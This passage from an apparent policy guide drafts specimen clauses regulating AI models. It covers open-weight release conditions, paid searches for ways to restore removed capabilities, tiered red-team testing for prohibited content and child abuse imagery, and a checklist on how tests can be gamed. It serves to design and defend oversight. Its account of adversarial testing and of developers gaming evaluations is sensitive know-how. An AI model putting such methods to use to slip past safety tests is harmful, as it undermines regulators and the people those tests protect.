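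This amendment carries a risk, because a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. For open weights, the regulator should therefore accept it only if the results hold or improve across several model sizes. The developer might also object that removing a skill such as hacking would ruin the model for programmers. That is a good reason to leave hacking off the list and control access to it instead.

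The figure of 470 hours would do little to reassure someone living in a city that a weapon could devastate, because a government or a rich group can spend far more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the danger from an open model depends partly on outsiders' resources and goals, which the developer doesn't control. No test can remove that risk, but a delay before publication would give more people a chance to find a weakness while the developer can still withdraw the model.

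> *Amendment.* Before publishing the weights, the developer must offer the model as a hosted service for at least 90 days and pay outsiders who find a way to restore the capability.

The officer faces a problem when someone else fine-tunes the published model and uploads a dangerous version, because the original developer may have complied with every subsection.

> *Amendment.* Anyone who publishes a modified version of a model counts as its developer under this clause. If a published model later fails, its developer must stop distributing it, warn the services that host copies and pass a new test before publishing any other weights.

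An anonymous uploader will ignore this duty, but the large websites that host models probably won't.

### Content exclusion

> **Specimen clause 3 (illustration, not existing law)**
>
> *Tier one: ordinary prohibited content*
>
> 1. For each kind of content, an independent tester must send the complete system at least 3,000 requests, unrelated to one another, like those made by people seeking that content. The tester must base them on blocked requests and on accounts that later proved abusive.
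> 2. Before release, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the system fails on less than 1% of such requests. Up to 20 failures in 3,000 meets this standard.
> 3. After release, the regulator may fine the developer only if it shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 1%, which requires at least 40 failures in 3,000. If a released system has 21 to 39 failures, the tester must run a larger test.
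> 4. The tester must write new requests every month and repeat the test after any important update.
>
> *Tier two: sexual images of children*
>
> 5. No failure rate is acceptable. The developer must compare every training image with lists of known abuse material, remove any matches, and check all requests and outputs while the system is in service.
> 6. Before each release, an authorised tester must spend at least 300 hours looking for ways to produce such images. The developer must fix every weakness found.
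> 7. On learning of such an image, the developer must block it, preserve the evidence and report it to the authorities within 24 hours. It must fix the weakness within 72 hours or suspend the feature.
> 8. The regulator may fine the developer or suspend the system for a breach of any of these duties. A victim may claim compensation even if the developer met all of them.

In tier one, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 3.5% chance of passing the first test, and one with a rate of 0.5% has about a 92% chance. The monthly update comes from the Chinese standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which calls for new test questions at least once a month and a safety assessment after important updates. The standard lets the provider do that assessment itself, but the clause assigns it to someone else.

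Tier two resembles duties that already apply to British websites. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*, platforms must assess the risk of child abuse material appearing, moderate content, and have effective systems for reporting and removing it. Ofcom announced tougher requirements on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*.

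Britain has also created a criminal offence with no permitted rate. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children can go to prison for up to five years. Company directors who agree to the offence are liable too. The offence was not in force when the Act became law. It also seems to leave out a general image generator that sometimes produces such images but was not designed to, the case tier two covers.

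A rule with no acceptable failure rate doesn't put every image generator in breach, though a developer may claim it does. The developer breaks tier two by neglecting a listed duty. If an image gets through even though the developer has met those duties, that triggers a response and possibly compensation. The developer has a better argument about testing, since the test itself may be illegal. The Act now lets ministers authorise testers. Under the plans in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and suspend an authorisation, and might make it a crime for testers to break the conditions.

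> *Amendment.* Subsection 6 takes effect only when the law protects authorised testers from prosecution. If the regulator shows that a system in either tier refuses more than 5% of similar but harmless requests, it may reject the system.

As drafted, the clause puts a sexual image that a stranger has made from a woman's photograph in tier one, alongside copied song lyrics, where one failure in 100 requests is acceptable. Such images should be in tier two. The British testing power also covers intimate images shared without consent, so a tester could search for these too.

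> *Amendment.* Tier two also covers sexualised images of identifiable people unless the developer has a record of their consent. The regulator may measure how often the system produces tier-two material and use a high rate as evidence that the developer neglected prevention.

Parents of abused children might object that permission to test isn't enough. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024. The specimen clause partly answers this objection by requiring the search before each release.

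**For the officer**, tier two fails when a developer publishes an image model's weights, because the developer can no longer check outputs or suspend the system.

> *Amendment.* A developer that publishes an image model's weights must first remove from its training data either all sexual images or all images of children.

This would make some lawful models less useful, and a determined abuser could train the missing half back in. But the abuser would then be adapting a tool to create abuse images, which the British offence targets.

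### A checklist for draft rules

1. **Would a system that did nothing pass?** If so, the test is too weak or the list of forbidden material is too short.
2. **Would a perfect system pass?** If not, look for grading errors, unfair comparison cases or a sample that is too small.
3. **Would two inspectors with the same results reach the same verdict?** They need a written limit, confidence level and rounding rule.
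4. **Which cases does the limit cover?** A rate for all traffic can hide a high rate among the requests that matter.
5. **What happens after an inconclusive result?** The rule should say who pays for the next test and whether the system can operate in the meantime.
6. **Who benefits from a small or careless test?** That party shouldn't choose the sample size.
7. **Can the developer see the questions, choose the tester or keep trying until it passes?**
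8. **Is the tested version the one people use, and what triggers a new test?**
9. **Who can change the numbers, and how far?**
10. **What can a victim do if the system passed?**
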